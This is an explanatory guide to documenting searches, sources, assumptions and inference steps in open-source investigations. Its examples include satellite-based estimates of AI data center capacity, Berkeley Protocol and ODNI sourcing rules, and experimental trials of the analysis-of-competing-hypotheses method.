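# Recording reasoning, corroboration and confidence in open-source findings

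## What the written record of an open-source finding is for

An open-source finding is a conclusion drawn from material that anyone may lawfully see, request or buy, such as satellite images, building permits, company statements and videos on social media. Human rights groups use such findings to document attacks on civilians, journalists use them to test official accounts, and research institutes use them to estimate how much computing capacity a country has for artificial intelligence (AI). The investigators often cannot visit the place they are studying, and their readers usually cannot either. Whether a reader should believe the finding therefore depends a good deal on the written record of what the investigators looked at, what they assumed and how they reasoned.

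The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), published by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, defines open-source information as what any member of the public can observe, purchase or request without special legal status or unauthorized access. Purchases include commercial satellite images and paid databases if the seller serves everyone, but not access to a database open only to police. A request means an application under freedom-of-information law, which a state agency must treat the same way whoever sends it. Writing to a witness to ask what happened does not count. Hacked and leaked files are technically open once they are online, but legal and ethical limits may still rule out some uses.

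### One roof, three claims

On August 18, 2026, a commercial satellite photographed Huawei's data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) published part of the image in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI. Two buildings in the campus's South zone have roofs crowded with cooling towers and chillers, which remove heat from the data center. Of two nearly identical buildings in the North zone, one has only three towers and a few small chillers, and the researchers could see no cooling equipment on the other.

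At a minimum, this image supports the claim that the South buildings are data centers, probably for AI. AI work runs on specialized chips, and servers full of them tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* treats cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation as the features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. The claim asserts little, so modest evidence is enough to support it. A skeptic could check it in an afternoon with the image and some photographs of known data centers.

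A claim about power requires more inference from the same roof. Cottier and Bye estimated that four buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West, have room for 286 megawatts of IT power. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment uses, excluding cooling and other losses; the power of a whole facility is typically 20 to 50% higher, according to Epoch AI. Satellite images don't show power directly, so the estimate relies on a model that links the type and size of a cooling unit to the heat it can remove. It also assumes that the builders matched the cooling to the computers inside. A reader may therefore accept that these are data centers but reject the power estimate.

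A figure for computing capacity is a much stronger claim still. Cottier and Bye estimate that the chips at work in the three buildings already running amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, meaning they believe there is a 90% chance that the true value lies in that range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) defines one H100-equivalent (H100e) as the peak performance of one H100, a chip made by the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI measures that peak in calculations on 8-bit numbers, a short format that it believes most developers of leading models use in training. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e.

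Nothing on the roof shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred the type from estimates of Huawei's sales and a four-month lag between sale and installation. Epoch AI's site record, *Huawei Horinger*, adds a reported figure of about 76% for how full the area's racks are. The top of the resulting range is almost four times the bottom.

Analysts disagree about how much of this chain an image can support. In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz wrote that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all hard to extract from satellite images. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a Federation of American Scientists report, recounts their argument and concedes that no image shows the chips, but defends using images to check visible construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Both sides could agree about every cooling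 tower in the Horinger photograph. If the record gives only the final number, a reader who sides with Heim and Pilz has to reject the whole finding. Recording the three claims separately lets that reader accept that the site is a data center, doubt the power estimate and reject the chip count.

### Evidence, assumption and judgment

In another of the federation's cases, the Emirati company Khazna announced on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" of its new data center in Ajman were complete. A satellite image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and later images showed the metal frames nearing completion only around August. The federation concluded that the company had announced the milestone too early.

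The images and the press release are the evidence, the material that bears on whether the claim is true. Lawyers use the word more narrowly, for proof of facts in an investigation or at a hearing, and OHCHR and the Berkeley center ask investigators to call everything else "information". An assumption is something an analyst takes as true, without direct evidence, in order to reach a conclusion. Here the assumption is that "steel structures" meant the metal frames visible from above, though the federation acknowledged that Khazna may have meant something else. A judgment is the conclusion the analyst draws from the evidence and assumptions, in this case that the announcement was premature. If the assumption is wrong, the judgment may be wrong too, even though every image is genuine.

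Corroboration is support for a claim from a source that did not get the claim from the first source. A photograph of finished steelwork would corroborate Khazna's press release, but ten newspapers that repeat the release do not.

Two further terms describe how sure an analyst is, and people often confuse them. Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true or that an event will happen. Confidence is a grade, usually low, moderate or high, for the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and someone who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but only the first has grounds for high confidence.

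### Courts

A judge has to know that the video shown in court is the one the investigator found. Lawyers must therefore usually establish its authenticity and its chain of custody, the dated record of who has held it and what they did with it. On *The Justice & Accountability Unit*, the website of their joint project, Bellingcat and GLAN describe courts as wary of online material that they may be unable to authenticate. The investigator may also have to testify about the search, perhaps years later, and answer opposing counsel's questions about what it left out. Most criminal courts convict only on proof "beyond reasonable doubt".

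The *Berkeley Protocol* is the most general answer to these demands. The Human Rights Center at Berkeley began the work with a meeting of lawyers, technologists, journalists and activists in 2009. The Center and OHCHR released an advance version in 2020, after more than 150 consultations, and the final version followed in 2022. The protocol follows two earlier UN protocols, on suspicious deaths and on torture, which gave doctors and lawyers a common standard for forensic work. It is meant to provide such a standard for online investigations of war crimes and human rights violations, so that courts can use the results and judges can tell good work from bad. It sets out principles and doesn't cover particular software, because software changes.

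Bellingcat, a collective of investigators and journalists, and the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers, began turning principles into working procedures after a 2018 workshop on the war in Yemen. They tested drafts on alleged airstrikes there. In 2021, with Swansea University, they staged a mock hearing on whether an English court would admit a piece of open-source evidence. The hearing supported admission, although it was a less demanding test than a real criminal trial. In December 2022, Bellingcat and GLAN published the *Methodology for Online Open Source Investigations into Incidents Taking Place in Ukraine*, a set of step-by-step procedures that they regard as consistent with the *Berkeley Protocol*. The *Methodology* requires investigators to look for material that could help a future defendant as well as material that could convict one.

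Bellingcat and GLAN launched the Justice and Accountability Unit, the team that used these procedures, in March 2022 and closed it in July 2025. GLAN's page about the unit says that the work continues at GLAN under the name DRAGNET. In its last year, the unit gave Ukraine's prosecutor general a dataset of more than 240 incidents connected with the destruction of the Nova Kakhovka dam. It was also revising its methodology. The two organizations promised to post the new text but have not yet done so, so outsiders can consult only the 2022 version.

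### The public and its editors

An editor may have a day to decide whether to run a story, and cannot wait for a file that would satisfy a criminal court. OHCHR and the Berkeley center acknowledge that their requirements may be stricter than those usual in journalism and human rights advocacy. Bellingcat separated the two kinds of work internally. Its analysts followed the war in Ukraine in real time for prompt publication, while its unit with GLAN worked slowly.

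Even a finding made quickly needs a thorough record. The public should be able to follow the finding and, ideally, repeat it. The Federation of American Scientists describes a good example in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI runs a data center called Colossus. Aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site by April 2025, but the permits on offer had been for 15. After residents complained, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines. Anyone could check that finding by counting the turbines in the photographs and comparing the total with the permits. An ordinary reader can't check the Horinger figure of 81,000 H100e by counting, so Cottier and Bye did well to publish the spreadsheet with their calculations.

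Amnesty International does much of its digital work with this audience in mind. Its digital investigations team, the Evidence Lab (formerly the Crisis Evidence Lab), combines witness testimony with satellite images, videos and other data to expose human rights abuses. In 2016 Amnesty founded the Digital Verification Corps, in which students authenticate videos and photographs from social media for its researchers. The students now come from six partner universities. The lab also publishes guides and case studies to teach journalists, students and other organizations the techniques.

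### Policymakers

A minister deciding on export controls for AI chips needs an answer before the decision is due, a statement of how likely it is to be right, and a warning if it depends on one doubtful assumption. Numbers alone are of little help to someone who will not rerun the model behind them. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, and its own total is more than 24 gigawatts. The research firm behind the paper, SemiAnalysis, sells its detailed data center model, so an official without a subscription has little basis for preferring that total to the other estimates.

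American intelligence agencies have written rules for this kind of reader. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 required the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, to make someone responsible for the quality of finished analysis. The rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. ODNI rewrote it as *Analytic Standards* (2015) and has amended it since; the U.S. Intelligence Community dates a further revision to June 2023. The directive covers analysis from every kind of source, including secret ones. Among other things, ODNI requires analysts to separate information, assumptions and judgments, and to distinguish likelihood from confidence. The official who receives the analysis is a friendly reader who serves the same government as the analyst and can ask for a further briefing.

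### An opposing state

The Federation of American Scientists already proposes satellite images as one means of checking compliance with future agreements, so the United States could plausibly cite the Horinger estimate against China in a dispute over an agreement to limit AI. Chinese officials, who could find out for themselves what is in the buildings, would read the record for a fault that let them dismiss the finding. They would probably challenge the sales estimates, the four-month lag and the occupancy of the racks rather than the photograph. Their objections might be right, but that could be hard to tell, because China might have to reveal the correct number to prove the estimate wrong.

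The UN, Bellingcat and GLAN, Amnesty and the American intelligence agencies each had readers other than a rival government in mind. The procedures that Bellingcat and GLAN designed with courts in mind come closest to meeting a rival government's scrutiny, because defense counsel in a criminal trial also read to find fault. But a trial has a judge who can question the investigator under oath and then settle the matter, while two rival governments may have no judge whom both accept. The other side will not be persuaded by the analyst's reputation or by a source it cannot inspect. Its specialists would need to be able to take the same images and formulas and either reach the same number or identify the step where they disagree.

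## Logging the search and describing the sources

An opposing state's specialists can redo a calculation if they have the images and formulas. To learn where else the investigator looked, which databases had nothing, and whether anyone searched for evidence against the finding, they need a search log, a dated record that the investigator keeps while working. They also need a short description of each source: who produced it, how the producer could know, and what reasons there are to doubt it. Human rights investigators have the more detailed rules for logs, and American intelligence agencies have those for describing sources.

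### What to write down while searching

OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center ask investigators to record four things about a structured search:

- the question that the search should answer;
- the known facts, the assumptions and the unknowns;
- the search terms, ideally in every relevant language and script;
- the search engines, and the path that led to each relevant item.

Investigators may start from an unverified lead, as long as they record it as an assumption. Assumptions influence which terms people search for. Someone who assumes that Huawei fills its Horinger campus with its own Ascend chips will search for "Ascend", find pages about Ascend and perhaps never check for Nvidia chips. If the log lists the assumption, a reader can at least see why the search covered only Ascend.

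The Berkeley Protocol does not require investigators to keep every search result, which it describes as "unduly burdensome" and of little value as proof. That is reasonable, since one query can return thousands of links. But its rule on recording searches concentrates on the terms and engines that led to relevant material, so an investigator could follow this rule and leave out every search that found nothing. Those searches are worth recording because, under a more general passage in the protocol, the records should let investigators explain in court the steps they took, or did not take, and why.

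When investigators watch the same source over time, such as a permit office's website, they list each site, the reason for watching it, the people responsible and how often they check. If software does the checking, the investigators record its name, its version and what they entered into it.

### How Bellingcat and GLAN keep the log

In the procedure that Bellingcat and GLAN wrote for Ukraine, the investigator creates a folder for each incident, with a document for research notes, a spreadsheet of links and a place for saved pages. The research notes contain the search log, which lists the key words, small variations on them and the search engines, with a reason for any search whose purpose is not obvious.

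While the investigator keeps a typed log, a browser extension called Hunchly saves every page they open in the window. Investigators may not edit the saved record. If it captures private information, they consult the lead researcher, who can make a note of the removal. The two records complement each other because Hunchly can't record why someone ran a search, and no investigator will reliably remember every page they opened. A reviewer can also compare them. If the typed log lists 12 searches and the saved pages show 40, the reviewer can ask about the other 28.

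When investigators find a video or photograph, they try to trace it to the earliest copy online and cite the person who posted that copy, even if they first saw a repost. The saved pages should show how the investigators got from the repost to the earliest copy. They also keep any later copy that is longer or sharper. Tracing an item to its origin also helps when someone later has to decide whether two sources are independent. The investigators enter relevant links in a separate spreadsheet, which a partner organization, Mnemonic, uses to archive the material. The log only has to point to the archived copy and its hash, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change.

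Bellingcat and GLAN also divide material into examinable and descriptive content. Examinable content, such as a video, a satellite image or a flight log, is material that an analyst can test with open-source techniques. Descriptive content, such as a news article about an attack or a witness statement that a charity has published, reports that something happened but gives the analyst nothing to test. Written items can also be examinable, as a photograph of a death certificate is. The division isn't a ranking, because descriptive content can be very reliable.

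The same labels would be useful in an estimate of computing capacity. The cooling towers at Horinger are examinable, because a skeptic can count them. The reported occupancy of the racks is descriptive, and a skeptic can only accept or reject it. Labeling each input would show a rival's specialists which parts of the estimate they could test themselves and which they would have to accept on someone else's word.

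### How American agencies describe sources

Intelligence Community Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers finished analysis that an agency sends to readers outside the agency. It dates from January 22, 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' online index, *Intelligence Community Directives*. The directive gives analysts three main ways to present their sources.

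A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever they name a source in the text, and whenever a judgment, an estimate or a confidence level depends on a source. They should cite the most original source suitable for use, giving its producer, title, date and enough detail for a reader to retrieve it.

A source descriptor is a brief note on the quality of one source. It may cover the source's age, expertise, motives, possible bias and access to the facts, and the chance that someone is using it to deceive. For Khazna's announcement about its steel structures in Ajman, a descriptor might read: "Statement by the company responsible for the site, which benefits from appearing to be on schedule."

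In a source summary statement, the analyst assesses the sources as a whole, explaining their strengths and weaknesses, which ones matter most to the main judgments, and where they support or contradict one another. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but unfortunately does not require them, even though they are the part a busy reader is most likely to use. In a statement for the Horinger estimate, the analyst could say that the image is good evidence of cooling equipment, but that the chip count depends heavily on sales estimates that outsiders can't easily check.

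The directive does not ask for a search log. Analysts may list supplementary references, but not merely to show how widely they searched. This restriction keeps the endnotes short for an official who trusts the agency, but a reader without that trust can't tell whether the analyst looked for contrary sources.

Two other provisions would cause trouble in a dispute between states. Agencies must remove the sourcing information from covered products before releasing them to the public, so a rival government would receive the judgment without the means to test it. A treaty dispute could also easily outlast the period for which agencies must keep records of cited sources that may change or vanish, such as web pages. That period is one year or, for a product with a stated time horizon, such as a National Intelligence Estimate, the length of that horizon or five years, whichever is shorter.

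### Public data, commercial data and AI output

ODNI added rules for open sources in Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, signed on December 2, 2024. Federal News Network reported that the standard replaced a 2017 version that was not public. The new text is public, and the government's intelligence.gov site lists it under *ODNI Releases Intelligence Community Standard for OSINT Discipline* (2025).

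The standard distinguishes publicly available information, such as a news article or a court filing, from commercially available information, which companies sell or license. The categories overlap because publicly available information also includes material available "by subscription or purchase". Pangea Research, in a commentary that quotes the standard, argues that the distinction matters because a reader can look up a court filing but may have to pay to check a database. The citation should show when a reader may have to pay for access.

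Data companies often resell material they did not collect. When they do, the standard calls for the citation to include who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted and what the seller changed. An analyst who takes a Chinese data center's power capacity from a subscription database would therefore have to find out whether the figure came from a permit, a company statement or the seller's own model. If the seller won't say, the analyst should record that.

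The 2024 revision was also the first to cover AI. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so the reader needs enough detail to judge how far to trust it. A checklist in Ervin Zubic's *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name, the model version and settings, measures of its accuracy and the origin of its training data. Babel Street, which sells software for this kind of research, published a sample entry with the name of an AI platform and the full prompt, a request for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*.

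An outside researcher using a commercial chatbot will often be unable to complete Zubic's list, because many developers disclose little about their training data. In that case, "not disclosed" is the correct entry. The rules may also change soon. Jason Barrett, the intelligence agencies' open-source executive, told GovCIO Media & Research that the standard was "the first of several updates".

### How logs fail

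Some investigators write the log after they have finished. The Berkeley Protocol allows this but recommends making the record as close to the time of the search as possible. A reconstructed log is often too tidy. Every search succeeds, and the first may include a company name or permit number that the investigator learned only later. The times on the saved pages usually reveal this. Readers can still use a reconstructed log to find documents, but it is much weaker evidence that the search was fair, so the investigator should label it as a reconstruction.

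Omitting searches that found nothing from the log does the most damage when the finding is that something does not exist. A reader who reads "the operator has no permit" should be able to check which names the investigator searched and which years the database covers. The log also has to distinguish an empty result from a failed attempt. *WebFetch — Icd 203 Pdf Primary* (2026), an entry from a published log of an AI-assisted search, does this well. It lists zero results for an attempt to fetch ODNI's analytic standards, along with the reason (the tool could not read the PDF) and the web page the researcher used instead. A reader who saw only the zero might have concluded that the document was not online.

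A one-sided search is easiest to spot in the list of search terms. Suppose someone estimating Huawei's capacity searched for "new cluster" and "record shipments" but never for "delayed", "canceled" or "idle". The estimate will probably be too high, even if every source in it is accurate. A list with no Chinese terms would also suggest a one-sided search. Bellingcat and GLAN keep their log partly to prove that investigators also looked for evidence in a defendant's favor. They warn that a defendant may be entitled to see the investigators' discussions, including any agreement to ignore inconvenient information.

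Even an honest, complete log does not guarantee that someone else will get the same results, because search engines and social media sites adjust what they show to the user's location and history. When one of Bellingcat's investigators opened a new research account, he at first saw mainstream coverage such as the BBC's, and the local Ukrainian and Russian material he wanted took about a week to appear. Bellingcat routes its investigators' connections through the United States by default and has them record any exception, which removes location as a source of variation but leaves the others. The saved pages are therefore important as proof of what the investigator saw.

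AI-assisted searches are even harder to repeat. The answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the settings or the model version, and the developer may withdraw the model. A log entry such as "asked an AI tool", without the prompt, the version or the saved answer, is close to useless. The best remedy is to treat the answer as a lead, open the document it points to and cite that document, so that the finding doesn't depend on repeating the search.

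This remedy doesn't work for negative results. If a chatbot reports that it found no permit, there is no document to open, and the reader can't be sure which databases it searched. A person should repeat the search in the permit database itself. The remedy is also impractical for a program that sorts thousands of satellite images. In that case, the log should record the program's accuracy and the confidence threshold the analyst chose.

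### What full logging costs

Bellingcat and GLAN's method assumes that investigators have separate computers for the work, highly secure storage and enough money to proceed "quite slowly". The two organizations found it hard to get several people to keep logs in the same way, and they accept that the method may not suit an organization that must process a lot of data quickly. They suggest that large organizations and those with volunteers consider a lighter version, and say that a court will not automatically exclude evidence because the investigators lacked such a thorough procedure.

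Full capture also creates records that someone has to review and protect. Hunchly saves a lot of material that could never matter in a trial, and lawyers may have to go through it before handing any over. The records can expose the false identities investigators use online. OHCHR and the Berkeley center therefore want reports to separate confidential details about sources and methods from the information a court must see. An investigator who intends to show a log to a rival state should make the same separation from the start.

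The software saves pages by itself, so most of the effort goes into the typed notes. For an estimate of computing capacity, it makes sense to leave the capture running throughout and type a full entry only when a search supplies a number that could noticeably change the estimate, or when the finding depends on something being absent. A newspaper with one day to publish could manage this. Logging every casual query in the same detail would add a lot of work, and a critic would learn very little from it.

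### A specimen entry

In the United States, large backup generators often need an air-quality permit, and the application usually lists their number and size. An investigator can use these figures to check an estimate of a data center's power. The place, companies and software in the following entry are fictional.

| Part of the entry | What the investigator wrote |
|---|---|
| Date and author | May 12, 2026. R. Okafor. All times UTC. |
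| Question | How many backup generators may the operator of the Larkfield data center install, and of what size? |
| Known | A satellite image from March 3, 2026 (item 2) shows 24 generators. County land records (item 4) name the owner as Tallow Creek Holdings. |
| Assumed | The operator needs a state air permit, and the state posts applications online. |
| Unknown | The name on the application. |
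| Search 1, 14:05 | State air-permit database, facility name "Larkfield", all years. No results. A test search for another data center found its permit, so the database was working. |
| Search 2, 14:11 | Same database, applicant "Tallow Creek", all years. No results. |
| Search 3, 14:16 | Same database, all applications from the county since January 2024. 31 results; read every title. One, which TCH Operations LLC filed in November 2024, gives the site's street address and lists 30 diesel generators of 3 megawatts each. Page capture is item 7; hash is in the archive sheet. |
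| Search 4, 14:32 | Looked for evidence against the figure of 30. Agency's public notices, application number with "amended", "withdrawn" and "denied". No results, but the page has no notices from before January 2025. |
| Search 5, 14:45 | FindWell 4.1, an AI search assistant, default settings. Prompt: "Find every air-quality permit for the Larkfield data center." The answer gave a permit number that belongs to a dry cleaner. Rejected it. Prompt and full answer are item 8. |
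| Still to do | Ask the agency, under the state's public records law, whether it has issued the permit. |

An investigator who stopped at 14:11 might have reported that the operator had never applied for a permit. The log lists the names the investigator tried, so the operator's lawyer could have answered at once that the application was under TCH Operations. The complete entry supports the narrower claim that a company at this address applied to install 30 generators. It does not establish that the state approved them, and the satellite image shows only 24.

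## Writing down the steps from evidence to conclusion

In the log entry for the fictional Larkfield site, the investigator called the building a data center from the first line without recording how they had reached that conclusion. A reader could repeat every search in the entry and still not know why the investigator thought it was a data center rather than a cold-storage warehouse. To explain that, the investigator has to write down the inference steps. Each step is one move from stated evidence and assumptions to a stated conclusion.

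### What each tradition requires

ODNI requires analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgments. They need to state an assumption only when it is the "linchpin" of an argument or fills an important gap in the information, and they should explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption is wrong. Where appropriate, they also name indicators, which are observations that would change the judgment. An analyst who infers from dense cooling that Larkfield runs AI chips might write: "We assume that the owner sized the cooling for the equipment now inside. If the owner was planning for growth, the building may hold ordinary servers."

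Analysts also have to assess plausible alternative explanations, particularly when the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects. When they return to a topic, they must state whether their main judgments have changed since the last publication and what new information or reasoning led to the current ones. ODNI tells them not to use boilerplate for this. Explaining changes would matter in a dispute between states, because opponents could easily attack an estimate that doubled between reports without explanation.

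The weak point is that the analyst decides which assumptions are linchpins, and a rival's specialists usually can't ask about the others.

For human rights investigations, OHCHR and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center ask for six sections in a written report:

- the objectives, including the research questions and any instructions from a client;
- the methods, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work;
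- the activities that matter to the findings;
- the data and sources, and how good they are;
- gaps and uncertainties in the data or the analysis;
- the results, with caveats, new leads and any recommendations.

Investigators may omit a section only for a reason they can state, such as keeping a source confidential. They must include exculpatory information, which points away from a suspect's guilt, and say whether they deliberately excluded any data. They must also separate public information, restricted information and their own opinions.

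None of the six sections is specifically for assumptions or rival explanations, although the rule on exculpatory information will bring in some rival explanations. An investigator could fill in every section and describe the data carefully, yet still not explain how the data led to the conclusion. A lawyer can ask the investigators about the missing steps at trial, but someone who has only the published report cannot.

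Bellingcat and GLAN use a template called an incident assessment. It opens with the location, the date and two to four key findings, with separate fields for the date sources claim and the date the investigators worked out. A summary of what news organizations and charities reported comes next, followed by the main part, which covers the material the investigators could test themselves. This part includes a timeline, and investigators may not fill its gaps with guesses. If they can't explain an event, they still record it and say why they can't explain it. Further sections contain any statements by the Ukrainian and Russian governments, a short conclusion and a list of further work. Investigators describe the attack but do not comment on whether it was lawful.

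The best instructions in the three sets of rules are to leave gaps open and to record what remains unexplained. At Larkfield, an investigator following the rule used for Ukraine would write: "The image shows 24. The application lists 30. We do not know why." The investigator would not guess that the six generators missing from the satellite image have yet to arrive. The section for official statements would also work well in a record about computing capacity. Huawei's account of its Horinger campus belongs in the file even if the investigators doubt it.

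None of the three organizations tells investigators exactly how to set out the argument. There are at least three ways to do it, and they suit different problems.

### A numbered table

The numbered table below sets out the missing argument for Larkfield, with one inference step in each row. All details are fictional, and the item numbers refer to saved files.

| Conclusion of the step | Evidence | Assumption | Best alternative | What would overturn it |
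|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The building in the satellite image is the one in the permit application. | Image of March 3, 2026 (item 2); address in the application (item 7); county parcel map (item 9). | The parcel map is up to date. | The application is for the building next door. | A site plan with a different outline. |
| 2. It is not a warehouse. | 40 large chillers and only two loading docks (item 2). | The units are chillers, as in a manufacturer's photographs (item 10). | A refrigerated warehouse. | Later images with lines of refrigerated trucks. |
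| 3. The owner wants it to keep running through a power cut. | 24 generators in the image (item 2); 30 in the application (item 7). | The generators are for backup. | The generators are the site's everyday power supply. | A permit that allows them to run all year. |
| 4. It is a data center. | Steps 2 and 3; no smokestacks or goods yard (item 2). | A factory of this size would have one or the other. | A factory that cannot tolerate a power cut, such as a chip plant. | A permit for solvents or other process chemicals. |
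| 5. It is mainly for AI. | Relative to floor area, the cooling equipment takes up four times as much space as at an ordinary data center nearby (item 11). | The owner sized the cooling for the equipment now inside. | An ordinary data center with room to grow. | A leasing brochure that offers only low-power racks. |

Most readers would accept the first four steps. Step 5 is much weaker because an owner may buy cooling years before filling the building, and other dense computing, such as cryptocurrency mining, also produces a lot of heat. As at Horinger, the investigator should therefore report "a data center" and "probably for AI" as separate findings.

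The table also makes changes easy to follow. Suppose that in July the investigator finds a brochure offering racks of 6 kilowatts each, which is normal for ordinary servers. The investigator keeps steps 1 to 4 and withdraws step 5, leaving its old wording visible with the date and the reason.

A numbered table works best when the argument is roughly linear, with each step depending on earlier ones. It shows less clearly how much depends on a single piece of evidence. Item 2 appears in four of the five rows, or all five if the investigator took the measurements in item 11 from the same image. If that image shows another site, nearly the whole argument fails, but a reader has to go through the evidence column to notice.

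### Argument maps

An argument map shows that dependence. The analyst puts the conclusion in a box at the top of a page, the reasons in boxes below it and the evidence for each reason below that, then joins them with lines. A good map shows which reasons work only in combination and which support the conclusion independently. Objections go in their own boxes, attached to whatever they weaken. On a map of the Larkfield argument, lines from almost every box would lead down to the one satellite image, and the investigator would quickly see that a second image was worth buying.

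Lawyers have had a version of this since 1913, when the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial. To make a Wigmore chart, the analyst lists and numbers every claim, draws a symbol for each, and connects the symbols to show which claims support or weaken others. The chart suits a case with many witnesses, documents and videos that bear on several disputed facts, such as an airstrike investigation. It is excessive for a short chain of reasoning like the one at Larkfield, and a chart of a large case can be hard to read for anyone who didn't draw it.

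American intelligence analysts may use such diagrams. ODNI encourages tables and flow charts where they show relationships better than prose, and lets analysts present an entire product visually.

### A grid of competing explanations

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for cases where an investigator has several plausible explanations and does not yet know which one to argue for. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends it particularly for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an audit trail.

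The procedure has eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence, and rates each item of evidence against each explanation in a grid, often from −2 (very inconsistent) to +2 (very consistent). The analyst then removes evidence that does not help distinguish between the explanations and adds up the negative ratings. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first. Finally, the analyst checks whether a few doubtful ratings could change the result, reports the conclusion, and lists future observations that would support or contradict it.

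A grid for Larkfield might look like this:

| Explanation | Large chillers | 30 backup generators | Two loading docks | Dense cooling | Sum of negative ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigerated warehouse | +2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Factory | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Ordinary data center | +2 | +2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| AI data center | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 0 |

The chillers fit every explanation, so the investigator can drop them as evidence. Only the dense cooling distinguishes the two kinds of data center. Someone who had only collected signs of AI might have missed how little evidence they had.

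The scoring is harder to defend because it ignores positive ratings, so an explanation that predicts nothing can beat one that fits most of the evidence very well. It also ignores how common each kind of building is. Suppose 10% of large data centers in the region are AI sites and 90% are ordinary, and cooling this dense is present at 80% of AI sites and 10% of ordinary ones. Out of 100 data centers, 8 would be AI sites with dense cooling and 9 would be ordinary sites with it. The chance that Larkfield is an AI site would be 8 in 17, or 47%, even though the AI explanation has the best score in the grid.

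### Trials of the grid

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) describes a January 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. The study had just 24 participants, and ACH reduced the bias only in those with no professional experience of analysis.

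The most informative trial took place at a British intelligence organization. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 working analysts to two groups. One group had a half-day of training in ACH and had to use it, while the other could work however it liked. Both groups had to judge which of four tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, and how common each of those 12 characteristics was in each tribe. According to probability theory, the most likely tribe was Conda, at 46%.

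ACH made almost no difference to accuracy. Nine of the 25 analysts who used it chose Conda (36%), as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Only three people in the ACH group took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 in the other group. The ACH users were also less consistent. Of the 25, 16 reached a final conclusion that matched their own revised grid. In the other group, the researchers could check 16 analysts, and all 16 reached conclusions that matched their earlier working. When the analysts later gave a probability for each of the four tribes, their totals, which should have been 100%, averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other. This difference between the groups could be due to chance.

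With about 25 people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and analysts rarely get such tidy evidence in practice. Dhami and colleagues reply that the method should do better on a tidy problem than on a messy one. The method did seem to help with the written record. In the ACH group, 23 analysts listed all 12 facts, compared with 17 in the other group, and 15 checked whether a change in their assumptions would alter the answer, compared with one.

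Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, used vaguer evidence, closer to what analysts normally see. They had 227 Canadians with university degrees each judge whether the graffiti in six cases was by a gang member or a street artist. The evidence consisted of background checks with words like "likely" and claims from informants of varying reliability. These cases had no correct answer, so the researchers tested whether people's answers agreed with one another and with the rules of probability. The ACH group did no better than the group without a technique. Its members also tended to treat evidence that favored both explanations equally as if it favored one.

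Other experiments have had similar results. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the effect of the order in which people receive evidence. In an experiment they ran with another colleague, ACH users tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. Someone investigating Larkfield could easily make this mistake by adding a column for the electrical substation next to the one for generators, which would count the site's need for power twice.

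Wilcox and Mandel (2024), in *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique*, found six experiments in seven articles. They concluded that ACH does little or nothing overall to improve judgment and may harm it, and they advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel was involved in several of the experiments, so more trials by other teams would be welcome, but Whitesmith's independent result agrees with the review's conclusion.

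Some changes to the grid may help. Heuer's version has the explanations across the top. In a study of 161 students and staff at a British university, most people who saw that layout relied on supporting evidence alone, while most who saw the same information with the explanations down the side did not. The Larkfield grid therefore lists them down the side. Dhami and colleagues also describe a trial with 20 students in which a tool that added prompts about premises and possible objections led to more explicit assumptions and more repeatable reasoning than plain ACH. The trial was very small, but its results are relevant because auditors need both of these qualities.

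On this evidence, investigators should ignore the grid's score and use the grid as a checklist, to make sure they check every explanation against every piece of evidence. Once a leading explanation emerges, the investigator can argue for it in a numbered table and put the strongest rivals in the column for alternatives. Anyone who does rely on the score has to state the scoring rule, because analysts who follow very different rules would all say that they had used ACH. In a handbook, for example, Britain's Ministry of Defence tells analysts to add up how well the evidence fits each explanation, which is very different from Heuer's rule.

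### Objections to written steps

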